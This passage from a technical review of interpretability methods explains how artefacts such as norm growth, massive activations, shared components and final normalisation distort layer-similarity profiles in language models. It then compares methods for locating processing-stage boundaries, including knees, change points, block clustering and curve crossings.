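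Csordás and colleagues measured the two quantities in the formula separately in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The relative length of the updates, $r$, stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. The cosine between update and stream changed sign at about the same depth, from mostly negative (except in the earliest layers) to positive. Equal updates would make similarity rise smoothly, so norm growth alone does not explain the sharp drop in $r$. A similarity profile would have combined the gradual and sudden effects in a single curve.

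The gradual rise in similarity is real evidence that the state's direction changes less at later layers, but it doesn't show that those layers write less or have a different function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that, because of normalisation, a layer's computation depends far more on the direction of the state than on its length. A smaller turn therefore means a smaller change in the next layer's normalised input. A simple baseline is to plot $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ at each layer, where $r$ is the measured length of the update relative to the state. This is the similarity we would see if every update were at a right angle to the state, so differences between the real profile and this curve come from the direction of the updates, while jumps in the curve itself come from their relative length.

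CKA does not escape the problem. Since it is also a cosine, a similar expansion applies. Nicolini's counterpart for CKA is

$$1 - \text{CKA} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, Q^2 \sin^2\Psi$$

For centred states $X$ and centred updates $S$, $Q$ is the size of the matrix $XS^\top + SX^\top$ relative to $XX^\top$, and $\Psi$ is the angle between those two matrices. He tested the formula on 200 random points in 32 dimensions, using random noise of increasing size as the update. The predicted score matched the measured one while $1 - \text{CKA}$ ranged over about eight orders of magnitude. He also computed CKA matrices for the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B but did not check the formula against them layer by layer, and random noise may be a poor stand-in for a trained layer's updates.

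If the updates are random, every coordinate has equal variance and there are many more inputs than coordinates, CKA equals $1/(1+r^2)$, the square of the cosine similarity. In the 40-layer example, CKA between neighbouring layers would rise from 0.917 to 0.980, a larger rise than in cosine similarity.

### The part that all inputs share

Hidden states for different inputs at the same layer often share a large component, which can make their cosine similarity high even when the parts that distinguish the inputs are unrelated. For example, suppose two states share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, orthogonal to both the shared component and the other state's own component. Their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9.

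With a shared part of length $c$, the cosine between unrelated inputs is $c^2/(c^2+1)$. If $c$ grows from 1 to 3 between one layer and the next, this cosine jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. In a study that compared only translations of the same sentence, the jump could look like a convergence point.

A component shared by all inputs can also make layers look different. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to every state, where the states have length 1 and the vector has length 3 and is at right angles to them. The cosine between each old state and its new one is 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees, but the differences between the inputs' states do not change.

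Anisotropy means that hidden states are unevenly spread over directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measure it as the share of the states' total squared length that lies along a single direction:

$$p_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $X$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the squared length along the direction that captures the most squared length. For a large set of states like the two above, $p_1$ is about 0.9, the same as the cosine between those two.

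Centring (subtracting the layer's average state) removes the shared part. In the example, this lowers the cosine between unrelated inputs from 0.9 to about 0, provided there are a fair number of inputs. With few inputs the cosine is biased below 0, because centred states sum to zero. It is always −1 with two inputs, and it averages $-1/(n-1)$ with $n$ unrelated inputs of equal length. Nicolini recommends centred cosine or CKA for comparing layers because a component specific to each layer can dominate the raw cosine. He also notes that dnhkng's multilingual comparisons become clearer after centring.

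What centring removes depends on the inputs. If they are all in English, the average includes whatever marks a state as English, so centring removes it. Centring also fails when the inputs form groups with different shared parts. Suppose half the states share a common part of length 3, the other half lack it, and each state also has its own part of length 1, unrelated to the rest. The average contains half of the common part, so centring leaves 1.5 of it in one group and −1.5 in the other. The centred cosine is then about 0.69 within a group and −0.69 between groups, even though the states' own parts are unrelated.

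### How massive activations make abrupt steps

Language models contain an extreme case of a shared component. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual values in the hidden states that were thousands of times larger than the rest. They count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced around 40,000 values at a layer, and at most four of them were massive.

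Within a given model, they always occur in the same places. In LLaMA2-7B they occupy two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. In other models, such as Mistral-7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words like "and" and "of".

The depth at which massive activations appear matters most for similarity profiles. Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through several models. In the 32-layer LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appeared at layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrank. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared at layer 4. In both models, they emerged within a single layer rather than gradually. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one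 feed-forward network. When that coordinate's value is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the network's output contains massive activations.

A rough calculation for LLaMA2-7B shows the size of this effect. The two largest values average about 2,560 and −1,510, which gives a vector of length about 3,000. An ordinary coordinate varies by about 0.3, so 4,096 of them give a length of about 19. If a layer adds the two large values to a state of length 19, the state turns by more than 89 degrees. States that contain both values have a cosine similarity above 0.999 with one another regardless of the input, and they keep nearly the same direction until those values fade. The similarity profile therefore shows a short early stretch of change, a long stable middle and a short late stretch of change, a pattern that researchers often take as evidence of processing stages.

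Whether this appears in a study depends on which tokens the study uses. If it averages over 20 tokens and one of them carries the pair of massive activations, the pair contributes a length of 150 to the average and the other 19 tokens contribute at most about 18. The averages of two unrelated sentences then have a cosine of about 0.99 or more. Using the last token is safer, unless it is a full stop. In LLaMA2-7B, the last token of a one-sentence input is often the first full stop, and then it carries massive activations. A sentence with an earlier full stop, for example in an abbreviation, would not have them on its last token, so a set with both kinds of sentence would split into the two groups described above.

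Centring may not be enough either. It barely helps in LLaMA2-7B, where the two largest values had standard deviations of 141 and 83 across the 100 sequences. Those are small next to the values' averages but large next to everything else in the state, so the two coordinates would still hold about 99% of the variance at that position after centring. Centring nearly solves the problem in LLaMA2-13B, where the standard deviations were 14.6 and 8.0, ordinary coordinates varied by about 0.6, and the two coordinates would hold only about 13% of the variance. Recomputing the profile without the affected coordinates or tokens is the more reliable check.

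Leaving massive activations out of a similarity measurement is different from removing them from the model. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead gave an accuracy of 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but its accuracy barely depends on how they vary between inputs. Because they act as a constant, a boundary between layers that they cause marks a real change in the network but carries little information about the text.

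Sun and colleagues also trained three small GPT-2 models, one of them with extra learned parameters that let attention use a constant directly. This model performed as well as the others but had no massive activations, and its largest values grew gradually with depth. They did not compute similarity profiles, but the result suggests that a model can perform as well without the abrupt step.

Other coordinates can distort a profile too. Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them at coordinates with massive activations. They also cite Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few coordinates of GPT-2's second-to-last layer dominated several standard similarity measures.

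### Compression valleys

The same large values can produce a sudden drop in measures of how many directions the hidden states use. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied one such measure, matrix-based entropy. It takes the hidden states of all tokens in one prompt, computes the share $p_j$ of their squared length along each principal direction, and combines the shares:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

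The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the squared length. In many models it falls early, stays low through the middle layers and rises again near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long token is enough to cause this. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the summed squared lengths of all the others. No direction captures more squared length than the top one, so the direction of the first token sets a lower limit for it. That direction captures all of $M$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of $R$, which depends on how closely the other tokens align with the first. With $c = M/R$, it follows that

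$$p_1 \geq \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

If the first token's squared length is 99 times the sum of the others' squared lengths, $p_1$ is at least 0.99 even when $\alpha$ is 0. With 100 tokens, the entropy is then at most about 2% of its maximum.

In Pythia 410M, the real values nearly matched these limits through the middle layers. Across six models, the layer-to-layer change in the length of the first token's vector correlated at −0.9 with the change in entropy. In each model, the step occurred at the same layer regardless of the prompt, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

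An intervention by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports the causal claim. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Attention sinks (heads that put much of their attention weight on the first token) also disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one step, and the entropy valley disappeared only when the intervention covered every step. In Gemma 7B, by contrast, the first token's vector is long from the start, and early layers shorten the other tokens' vectors.

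Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of the layers, compress it until about 85% and then refine it for output. Massive activations appear at the first boundary and disappear at the second. The attention sinks are good evidence that attention changes at the first boundary. The low entropy is weaker evidence that the model compresses information about the text, because the theorem shows that a single token with a large enough norm lowers the entropy even if the other tokens' states are as varied as before. Recomputing the entropy without the first token and any others that carry massive activations would show whether the remaining states also become less varied.

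### The final normalisation

Some software stores the raw output of every layer except the last, whose output it stores after the normalisation that precedes the unembedding. The last step in the profile then compares a raw vector with a normalised one.

Dividing a state by its length leaves cosine unchanged, but normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. With weights of 3 and 1, the state $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 1)$, and the cosine between them is 0.89. The change can be much greater if the weights shrink or enlarge a coordinate that holds a massive activation. CKA can change even without the weights, because normalisation divides each input's state by a different number.

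A jump caused by the final normalisation appears only at the last stored state. A late change that begins several layers before the end needs another explanation. A researcher can avoid the artefact by recording the last layer's output before the normalisation. Applying the final normalisation to every layer also makes the states comparable, but it changes the whole similarity profile because the normalisation's weights stretch every layer's states.

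### Blocks that a few inputs produce

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported blocks of similar layers in the CKA matrices of image networks that were large relative to their training set. Inside a block, most of the variance in the states lay along one direction, the first principal component, which each layer passed on to the next. The blocks also differed between networks that had the same design but different random starting weights.

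*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced this component to the few dominant images mentioned earlier, whose projections on it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The dominant images had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another network of the same design. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

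They then removed the images with the largest projections and computed CKA again. Without the top 10%, the block disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. CKA weights each component by its variance, so if two layers share a component that accounts for 96% of the variance in each layer, their CKA is at least 0.998, regardless of the other components.

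That experiment used image networks, so it doesn't show that the blocks in language models have the same cause. But massive activations could have the same effect when a study treats every token as a separate input. With the LLaMA2-7B figures above, if one token in 1,000 has a state of length 3,000 and the rest have length 19, that token accounts for about 96% of the total squared length. CKA between any two layers from 2 to 30 would then be close to 1, and the matrix would show a large block with sharp edges. Removing the tokens with the largest projections, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images, would show whether the edges remain without them.

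### Comparing with random weights

Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Any similarity it shows comes from the architecture and the inputs. The comparison is especially useful for norm growth. According to Csordás and colleagues, the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward networks in an untrained model have the same expected length at every layer. The similarity of neighbouring layers should therefore rise smoothly, much as in the 40-layer example.

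Untrained models can give a high baseline for similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) computed CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 language models, using the hidden state at the last input token of 800 reasoning problems. The average was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. The overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes their representations less similar.

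Sample size may account for some of the 0.864 similarity. Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA, which is biased upward when there are few inputs relative to coordinates. With 800 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the approximation from Murphy and colleagues gives 0.84 even for unrelated random states. Centring does not remove this bias. But the bias cannot explain the whole result, because chance would produce a neighbour overlap of only about 0.006.

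The study compares different models, not the layers of one model, and does not state which layers the two averages cover, so it gives no estimate of how similar the layers of an untrained model are to each other. The relevant control for a claim about boundaries is the same layer-by-layer profile from an untrained copy of the model.

The random-weight control can't rule out a jump caused by massive activations, because these develop during training. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues first saw them around step 1,000 of 143,000. An untrained copy would therefore lack the jump, and a researcher could take the difference as proof that the jump reflects something the model has learned about language. The control needs to be combined with a check for large activation values.

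The table lists the artefacts with their usual signs and a check for each.

| Artefact | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Norm growth | Similarity of neighbouring layers rises smoothly with depth | Plot the relative length and the angle of the updates separately |
| Component shared by all inputs | Unrelated inputs also score high | Centre each layer; compare with unrelated pairs |
| Groups with different shared parts | Centred scores are high within groups and negative between them | Use the same final token throughout, or centre each group separately |
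| Massive activations | An abrupt step at the same early layer for every input, often reversed in the last few layers | Plot the largest values at each layer; leave out those coordinates or tokens |
| One very long token | Entropy falls where the first token's length jumps | Compute the entropy without that token |
| Final normalisation | A jump at the last stored state only | Record the last layer's output before normalisation |
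| A few dominant inputs | A large, nearly uniform block in the CKA matrix | Remove the 1% and then the 10% of inputs with the largest projections on the first principal component |
| Architecture | An untrained model gives a similar profile | Run the same analysis with random weights |

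## How is a boundary located in the measurements?

After checking for artefacts, a researcher still has to turn a curve or a matrix into a layer number. Several methods do this, but most of them return a boundary even for a perfectly smooth curve, and different methods can give different boundaries for the same curve. The invented profile below, for a model with 11 layers, shows both problems. Each value is the similarity between the hidden states before and after one layer.

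| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Most people would probably say that the stable middle runs from layer 3 to layer 9.

### The largest change between neighbours

The simplest rule is to subtract each value from the next and put a boundary where the difference is largest. Here the largest rise is 0.18, between layers 1 and 2, and the largest drop is 0.17, between layers 10 and 11. By this rule, the middle section is two layers longer than it looks.

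Because the rule uses only two values at a time, a single noisy layer can produce a boundary. The rule can also miss gradual change. If similarity rises by 0.3 in equal steps over ten layers, no single difference exceeds 0.03, so the rule would place the boundary at a random fluctuation of 0.04 elsewhere.

A threshold can replace the maximum, but some thresholds fix the number of boundaries in advance. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) measures the average length of the hidden states at each layer and flags every layer where the change from the previous one reaches the 75th percentile of all such changes. This flags about a quarter of the layers in any model, so about 20 in a model with 80 layers. If the length grew by the same percentage at every layer, the rule would flag the last quarter of the network, even though those layers behave no differently from the others. The paper says that the flagged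 layers correspond to "computational phase transitions", but the rule would flag layers whether or not such transitions exist, so the flags are not evidence for them.

### The knee of the curve

A knee is the place where a curve bends most, for example where a steep rise flattens out. One way to find it is to draw a straight line (a chord) between two points on the curve and pick the layer where the curve is farthest from the line.

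A profile that rises and then falls needs two chords. In the example, the first runs from layer 1 to layer 6, where the similarity is 0.96. The chord's height at layers 2 to 5 is 0.688, 0.756, 0.824 and 0.892, and the profile lies above it by 0.112, 0.174, 0.126 and 0.068. The gap is largest at layer 3, so that is the first knee. The second chord runs from layer 6 to layer 11, and the profile is farthest above it at layer 9, by 0.14, so that is the second knee. The knees are the first and last layers of the middle stretch, and in this example they are the same layers one would pick by eye.

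Lombardo and colleagues used this method for the most detailed published attempt to locate boundaries in language models. Each of their lenses corrects the hidden state at one layer so that the model's own unembedding can read the final prediction from it:

$$\tilde{h}_l = (I + A_l)\, h_l + b_l$$

They trained the lenses on 226 million tokens of text. They then took the $k$ directions of the hidden state that $A_l$ corrects most strongly, which together span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The similarity score is the average cosine of the $k$ angles:

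$$\text{similarity}_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} \cos\theta_r$$

The score depends on $k$ as well as on the model. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have a root-mean-square cosine of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.39 when $k$ is 15% of $d$ and 0.71 when $k$ is 50% of $d$. So a large $k$ makes all layers look alike, while a very small $k$ makes the profile noisy. Lombardo and colleagues located the boundaries with $k$ at 5%, 10% and 15% of $d$ and took the most common location, or the median if all three differed. The three locations could differ by one to three layers.

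The early, middle and late stretches took up on average 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The spread between models was 6.9, 12.4 and 8.6 percentage points. The boundaries moved little when $k$ varied from 1% to 50%.

The method assumes that the profile has one rise and one fall. It splits the profile at the middle layer and locates exactly one knee in each half, so it cannot return a boundary at half depth, or three boundaries, or none. To support the assumption, Lombardo and colleagues fitted four families of curves to the profiles. The fits had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for most models and 0.75 at worst, and the two more flexible families did no better than the two that allow only a single peak. This is good evidence that the profiles have one broad hump, but a hump has clear boundaries only if it is a plateau with steep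 sides rather than a gently curved arch.

The average widths don't show whether a boundary exists either. If the profile were a parabola, which has no boundary, the two chords would still put the knees at one quarter and three quarters of the depth. The resulting widths of 25%, 50% and 25% are all within the reported spread.

How the widths change with depth is better evidence. On a parabola, each added layer would lengthen the early and late stretches by a quarter of a layer each and the middle by half a layer. The table compares these rates with the slopes that Lombardo and colleagues measured.

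| Growth per added layer | Parabola | Qwen2.5 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stretch | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Middle stretch | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Late stretch | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

In Qwen2.5, nearly all the extra layers in deeper models are in the middle stretch, which a smooth arch cannot explain. In OLMo2, the late stretch also grows more slowly than it would on a parabola, but the early stretch grows at almost exactly the parabola's rate. These slopes are uncertain because, with eight models in total, each family's line has only a few points.

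Lombardo and colleagues also measured hit rates, the share of positions at which the lens ranks the model's final prediction first. They report 28% to 33% at layer 1 (about 20% in their introduction), rising to about 56% in the middle stretch. The hit rate increases steadily across both boundaries in all eight models, and the advantage of counting the top five candidates instead of the top one shrinks just as smoothly. The boundaries therefore do not mark a sudden gain in information about the next token.

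Applying the unembedding to the hidden state without a learned correction gives a hit rate of about 1% in the early stretch, 3% to 10% in the middle and 30% to 50% after the late boundary. Updates also become up to ten times longer in the late stretch, and in seven of the eight models they spread over fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the model narrows down its candidates in the middle and puts its choice in a readable form at the end. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on any hidden state.

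Training noise could also explain the falling similarity in the last layers. The closer a layer is to the output, the less its lens has to correct, and the score does not depend on the size of the correction. If $A_l$ is small, its leading directions may be mostly noise, which lowers the similarity of neighbouring lenses. Training two lenses per layer on different texts and comparing the two would show how large this effect is.

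### Least-squares change points

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for finding where the behaviour of a series changes. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) describes every method as a combination of a measure of how homogeneous each segment is, a way to search for the best places to cut the series, and a rule for the number of cuts.

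The usual cost for finding changes in level is the squared error. For a segment of the profile, one takes the average and adds up the squared distances from it. The best segmentation with cuts $\mathcal{T}$ minimises the total over all segments plus a penalty $\beta$ for each cut:

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \; \sum_{l \in \text{segment}} (s_l - \bar{s}_{\text{segment}})^2 \; + \; \beta\,|\mathcal{T}|$$

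Here $s_l$ is the similarity at layer $l$. Without the penalty, the method would cut between every pair of adjacent layers and reach an error of zero. A small $\beta$ produces many cuts, some of them due to noise, and a large $\beta$ produces cuts only at the biggest changes or none at all.

In the example, cutting after layers 2 and 10 leaves a total error of 0.021, compared with 0.031 for cuts after layers 2 and 9, which look right by eye. The 0.031 is made up of 0.016 in the first segment, 0.001 in the middle and 0.014 in the last. Moving the second cut reduces the error because layer 10, at 0.88, is closer to the middle segment's average of about 0.95 than to layer 11, at 0.71. Grouping layer 10 with layer 11 produces an error of 0.014, while keeping it in the middle segment adds only about 0.004.

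The table shows the best cuts for each number of cuts and the range of penalties that selects them.

| Cuts | Best positions (after layer) | Squared error | Range of $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.139 | above 0.074 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.065 | 0.044 to 0.074 |
| 2 | 2 and 10 | 0.021 | 0.016 to 0.044 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 10 | 0.005 | 0.0045 to 0.016 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 9 and 10 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 to 0.0045 |

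The best single cut falls after layer 1, but the best pair of cuts does not include it. Binary segmentation, a popular shortcut, finds the best single cut, keeps it and then looks for the next, so in this example it would return cuts after layers 1 and 10, with an error of 0.023. Dynamic programming finds the exact best segmentation by first solving every shorter stretch of layers and then building the full solution from those results. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers, which is manageable for a network with 100 layers.

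Choosing $\beta$ is harder because standard criteria derive it from the amount of noise, assuming that the values scatter randomly around flat levels. A similarity profile averaged over thousands of texts has almost no noise, and the small differences between its layers are real, so a penalty based on noise alone would put a cut at nearly every layer. Trying many penalties, as *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) proposes, and checking which cuts remain as the penalty changes is more informative. In the example, no number of cuts clearly stands out. As the penalty falls, the method keeps adding cuts at the two ends because it can only represent a slope as a series of flat steps.

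Truong and colleagues describe another useful check, which is to list the best few segmentations instead of only the best one. For two cuts, the next best after layers 2 and 10 are layers 1 and 10 (0.023), layers 2 and 9 (0.031), and layers 1 and 9 (0.035). The best two segmentations are so close that the position of the early cut is uncertain by one layer. The position of the late cut is more certain, assuming the segments are flat.

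If each segment can instead be a sloping line, the best two cuts fall after layers 2 and 9, with an error of 0.0005, and cuts after layers 3 and 9 are nearly as good. The late boundary moves back to where one would place it by eye. This error isn't comparable with the 0.021 for flat segments, because a sloping line fits any two points perfectly. But the example shows that the position of a boundary can depend on whether the method fits flat or sloping segments.

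The mathematical guarantees for these methods don't help much here, because they typically apply as a series grows without limit, and a model has at most a hundred or so layers. They also cover the position of a cut only as a fraction of the whole length. Truong and colleagues note that the error in the position itself generally does not shrink to zero, even in simple cases, so an error of a layer or two is normal.

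### Blocks in a similarity matrix

A profile of neighbouring layers uses only the entries next to the diagonal of the similarity matrix, while the full matrix also compares distant layers, such as 12 and 30. Some researchers identify blocks of similar layers in the matrix by eye. *CAST* (2025), for example, identifies three phases from the blocks in a CKA matrix with an RBF kernel and treats the edges of the blocks as confirmation that the phases perform different operations. Using an algorithm to find the edges at least makes the choice reproducible.

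One type of algorithm divides the layers only into contiguous blocks. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) developed one for vision transformers, which process images. The user chooses the number of blocks. The algorithm scores each block by the average similarity of all pairs of layers in it, then uses dynamic programming to find the division with the highest total score. In DINOv2-B, a 12-layer image model, two blocks covered layers 1 to 7 and 8 to 12. With three blocks, the divisions were layers 1 to 7, 8 to 10, and 11 to 12.

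This score has a side effect. A block that contains a single layer has an average similarity of 1, the highest possible, so the user also has to set a minimum length. Even then the score favours unequal blocks. Suppose similarity falls evenly with the distance between layers, so that the matrix has no blocks at all:

$$S_{ij} = 1 - c\,|i-j|$$

The average similarity in a block of $n$ layers is then $1 - c(n^2-1)/(3n)$. If 30 layers are split into three blocks of at least three layers each, the sum of the three averages is highest for blocks of 3, 3 and 24 layers. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the sum, so a short early block, a long middle block and a short late block also reach this maximum.

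The kernel cost in the review by Truong and colleagues weights blocks differently. For a matrix with ones on the diagonal, the cost of a block of $n$ layers is $n$ minus $1/n$ times the sum of the block's entries. On the same matrix, this cost gives three equal blocks of 10 layers. Neither answer is meaningful, because the matrix has no boundaries, though both look as definite as a real one would.

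Jacobs and colleagues tested their blocks by training copies of an image model that replaced each block with a single layer applied repeatedly. Copies built on the detected blocks were often more accurate than copies built on random divisions, by more than one standard deviation. This is evidence beyond the similarity matrix itself that the boundaries matter for what the layers compute, at least in image models.

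Other algorithms ignore the order of the layers. Nicolini clustered the 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B this way. He computed CKA matrices from the tokens of the model's answers to 100 maths problems and 100 philosophy questions and averaged them for each task. For the maths matrix he converted each similarity into a distance:

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{2(1 - \text{CKA}_{ij})}$$

He then used complete-linkage clustering, which starts with each layer as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose most distant members are closest together. He stopped at six clusters and merged the three earliest by hand, which left four groups: layers 0 to 18, 19 to 49, 50 to 62, and layer 63 alone.

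Two layers did not fit the order. Layer 63, the last, joined the rest of the tree at a distance of about 1.35, which corresponds to a CKA of 0.09. Nicolini attributes this to the unembedding, but the final normalisation also typically produces a jump at the last stored state. Layer 58 was closer to layer 63 than to layers 57 and 59, so Nicolini, not the algorithm, placed it in the group of layers 50 to 62. An algorithm that required contiguous groups would have hidden this anomaly, which is a good reason to run algorithms both with and without that requirement.

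The two tasks gave nearly the same matrix, with a correlation above 0.97, although the early boundary shifted by one or two layers. The choice of method made a larger difference. Nicolini placed the middle stretch at roughly layers 17 to 55 by eye, while the clustering ended it at layer 49. Contiguous groups are weak evidence of separate stages, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and tend to cluster together even without distinct stages.

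### Where two curves cross

The methods so far look for a change in one profile or matrix. Locating a convergence point means comparing two groups of input pairs, such as dnhkng's pairs that share a topic and pairs that share a language. A natural boundary is the layer where the same-topic pairs become more similar than the same-language pairs.

If the first curve is 0.14 below the second at layer 12 and 0.01 above it at layer 13, linear interpolation puts the crossing at $12 + 0.14/0.15$, or about 12.9. The uncertainty in the crossing is roughly the error in the gap divided by how fast the gap changes. An error of 0.05 makes the crossing uncertain by a third of a layer if the gap changes by 0.15 per layer, and by five layers if it changes by 0.01 per layer.

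A crossing doesn't show that either curve changes abruptly, because two straight lines also cross at a point. Where the curves cross also depends on the comparison group. If the topics were more alike, sentences in the same language would have more similar hidden states, and the crossing would come at a later layer with no change in the model.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* plots the gap itself. Its convergence index at layer $l$ is the average distance between inputs from different categories minus the average distance between inputs from the same category:

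$$\text{CI}(l) = D_{\text{between}}(l) - D_{\text{within}}(l)$$

The index is zero where the two curves cross and positive where categories form clusters. The paper reports it for 30 short prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was near zero in the early layers, rose from about the middle of the network and peaked at 0.41, 0.58 and 0.53 respectively. With randomly shuffled category labels, the peaks were 0.02 or 0.03.

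Shuffling the labels is a good control and shows that the clusters reflect the categories, but it doesn't show that the index rises because the clusters get tighter. The paper first scales every hidden state to length 1, so a component shared by all inputs makes all the distances smaller. If the length of that component falls from 3 to 1 relative to the rest, both distances and the index grow by a factor of 2.2, even though the clusters haven't changed. The ratio of the two distances would not have this problem.

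Two of the other controls add little. One shuffled the layers, which removed the steady rise, but shuffling would remove any steady rise, whatever its cause. The other repeated the plots with three projection methods, but the paper's numerical results don't use a projection. A comparison with untrained models was more useful. In those models, the similarity of neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 throughout and the three stretches did not appear.

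The paper uses a fixed formula to put its phase boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth, but its own measurements don't single out those depths. The paths of the hidden states bent most between 20% and 45% of the depth, the two senses of ambiguous words began to separate at about 22%, and categories began to converge at about half depth. The caption of the figure on ambiguous words refers to "mock data", so that figure needs checking. For GPT-2, the text describes a growth in distance from 0.11 to 0.67 as 5.6-fold, but it is 6.1-fold.

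### Telling a step from a ramp

None of these methods tests whether a boundary is abrupt. For that one needs the transition width, the number of layers over which the change takes place. A common choice is to fit an S-shaped curve,

$$s(l) = a + \frac{b}{1 + e^{-(l - l_0)/w}}$$

where $a$ and $a+b$ are the levels before and after the change and $l_0$ is its centre. The curve covers the range from 10% to 90% of the change in $4.4\,w$ layers. A width of about one layer is a step, and a width of ten layers in a 40-layer model is a ramp.

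Identifying a jump between two levels requires a flat stretch on both sides of it. Many similarity profiles have only one flat stretch, in the middle, because the values are still changing at the first and last layers. In the worked example, we can see where the middle plateau ends, but the network ends before we can tell whether the late layers settle at a new level. In such cases, reporting where the plateau begins and ends is more accurate than claiming a jump.

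Measurement and processing choices can make an abrupt change look gradual, or a gradual one look abrupt. If a study records every fourth layer, a change that takes one layer can look the same as one that takes four. Smoothing spreads every abrupt change over more layers. Lombardo and colleagues smooth their profiles with a Gaussian that has a standard deviation of two layers, which would spread a one-layer jump over about five layers. This makes the knees more stable, but it means the smoothed curve can't be used to judge how abrupt a change is.

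Averaging over inputs also hides abrupt changes. Suppose the similarity for each text jumps at a single layer, but that layer varies evenly between 10 and 20 across texts. The average profile then climbs steadily over those ten layers. Locating the boundary separately for each text distinguishes this case from one in which the change is gradual within each text.

Resampling shows how precisely the data determine a boundary's position. One draws texts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the profile, locates the boundary again and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the texts form related groups, as with dnhkng's translations of eight topics, one has to draw whole groups, because translations of the same sentence are not independent. A narrow range of results means that the position is reproducible, but the change may still be gradual, since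 the knee of a smooth arch would also be very stable with 10,000 texts.

The most important comparison is therefore with a smooth null model, a curve that resembles the data but has no boundary. For a parabola measured at 11 layers, the best two least-squares cuts fall after layers 2 and 9 and remove 81% of the squared error, only slightly less than the 85% removed by the best two cuts in the worked example. A parabola fitted to the example leaves an error of 0.014, compared with 0.021 for three flat levels, even though it has fewer parameters. By this test, the example profile is closer to a smooth arch than to three distinct levels.

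If a measurement followed a parabola across the layers of a deep network, least squares would place the best two cuts at about 18% and 82% of the depth. Because a smooth arch can produce a short early stretch, a long middle and a short late stretch, finding this pattern is not enough to establish three stages.

### A procedure for locating and testing a boundary

1. Before looking at any results, decide on the similarity measures, the token position, the largest number of cuts and the range of penalties.
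2. Collect several thousand texts that end in the same token. Run the model on them and store the hidden state at that position for the embedding and every layer, taking the last one before the final normalisation.
3. Run the artefact checks from the previous section, including massive activations, and remove the affected tokens or coordinates.
4. Compute the average angular distance between neighbouring layers and the full matrix of debiased CKA scores. For questions about meaning, also compute the similarity of matched and unmatched input pairs at each layer.
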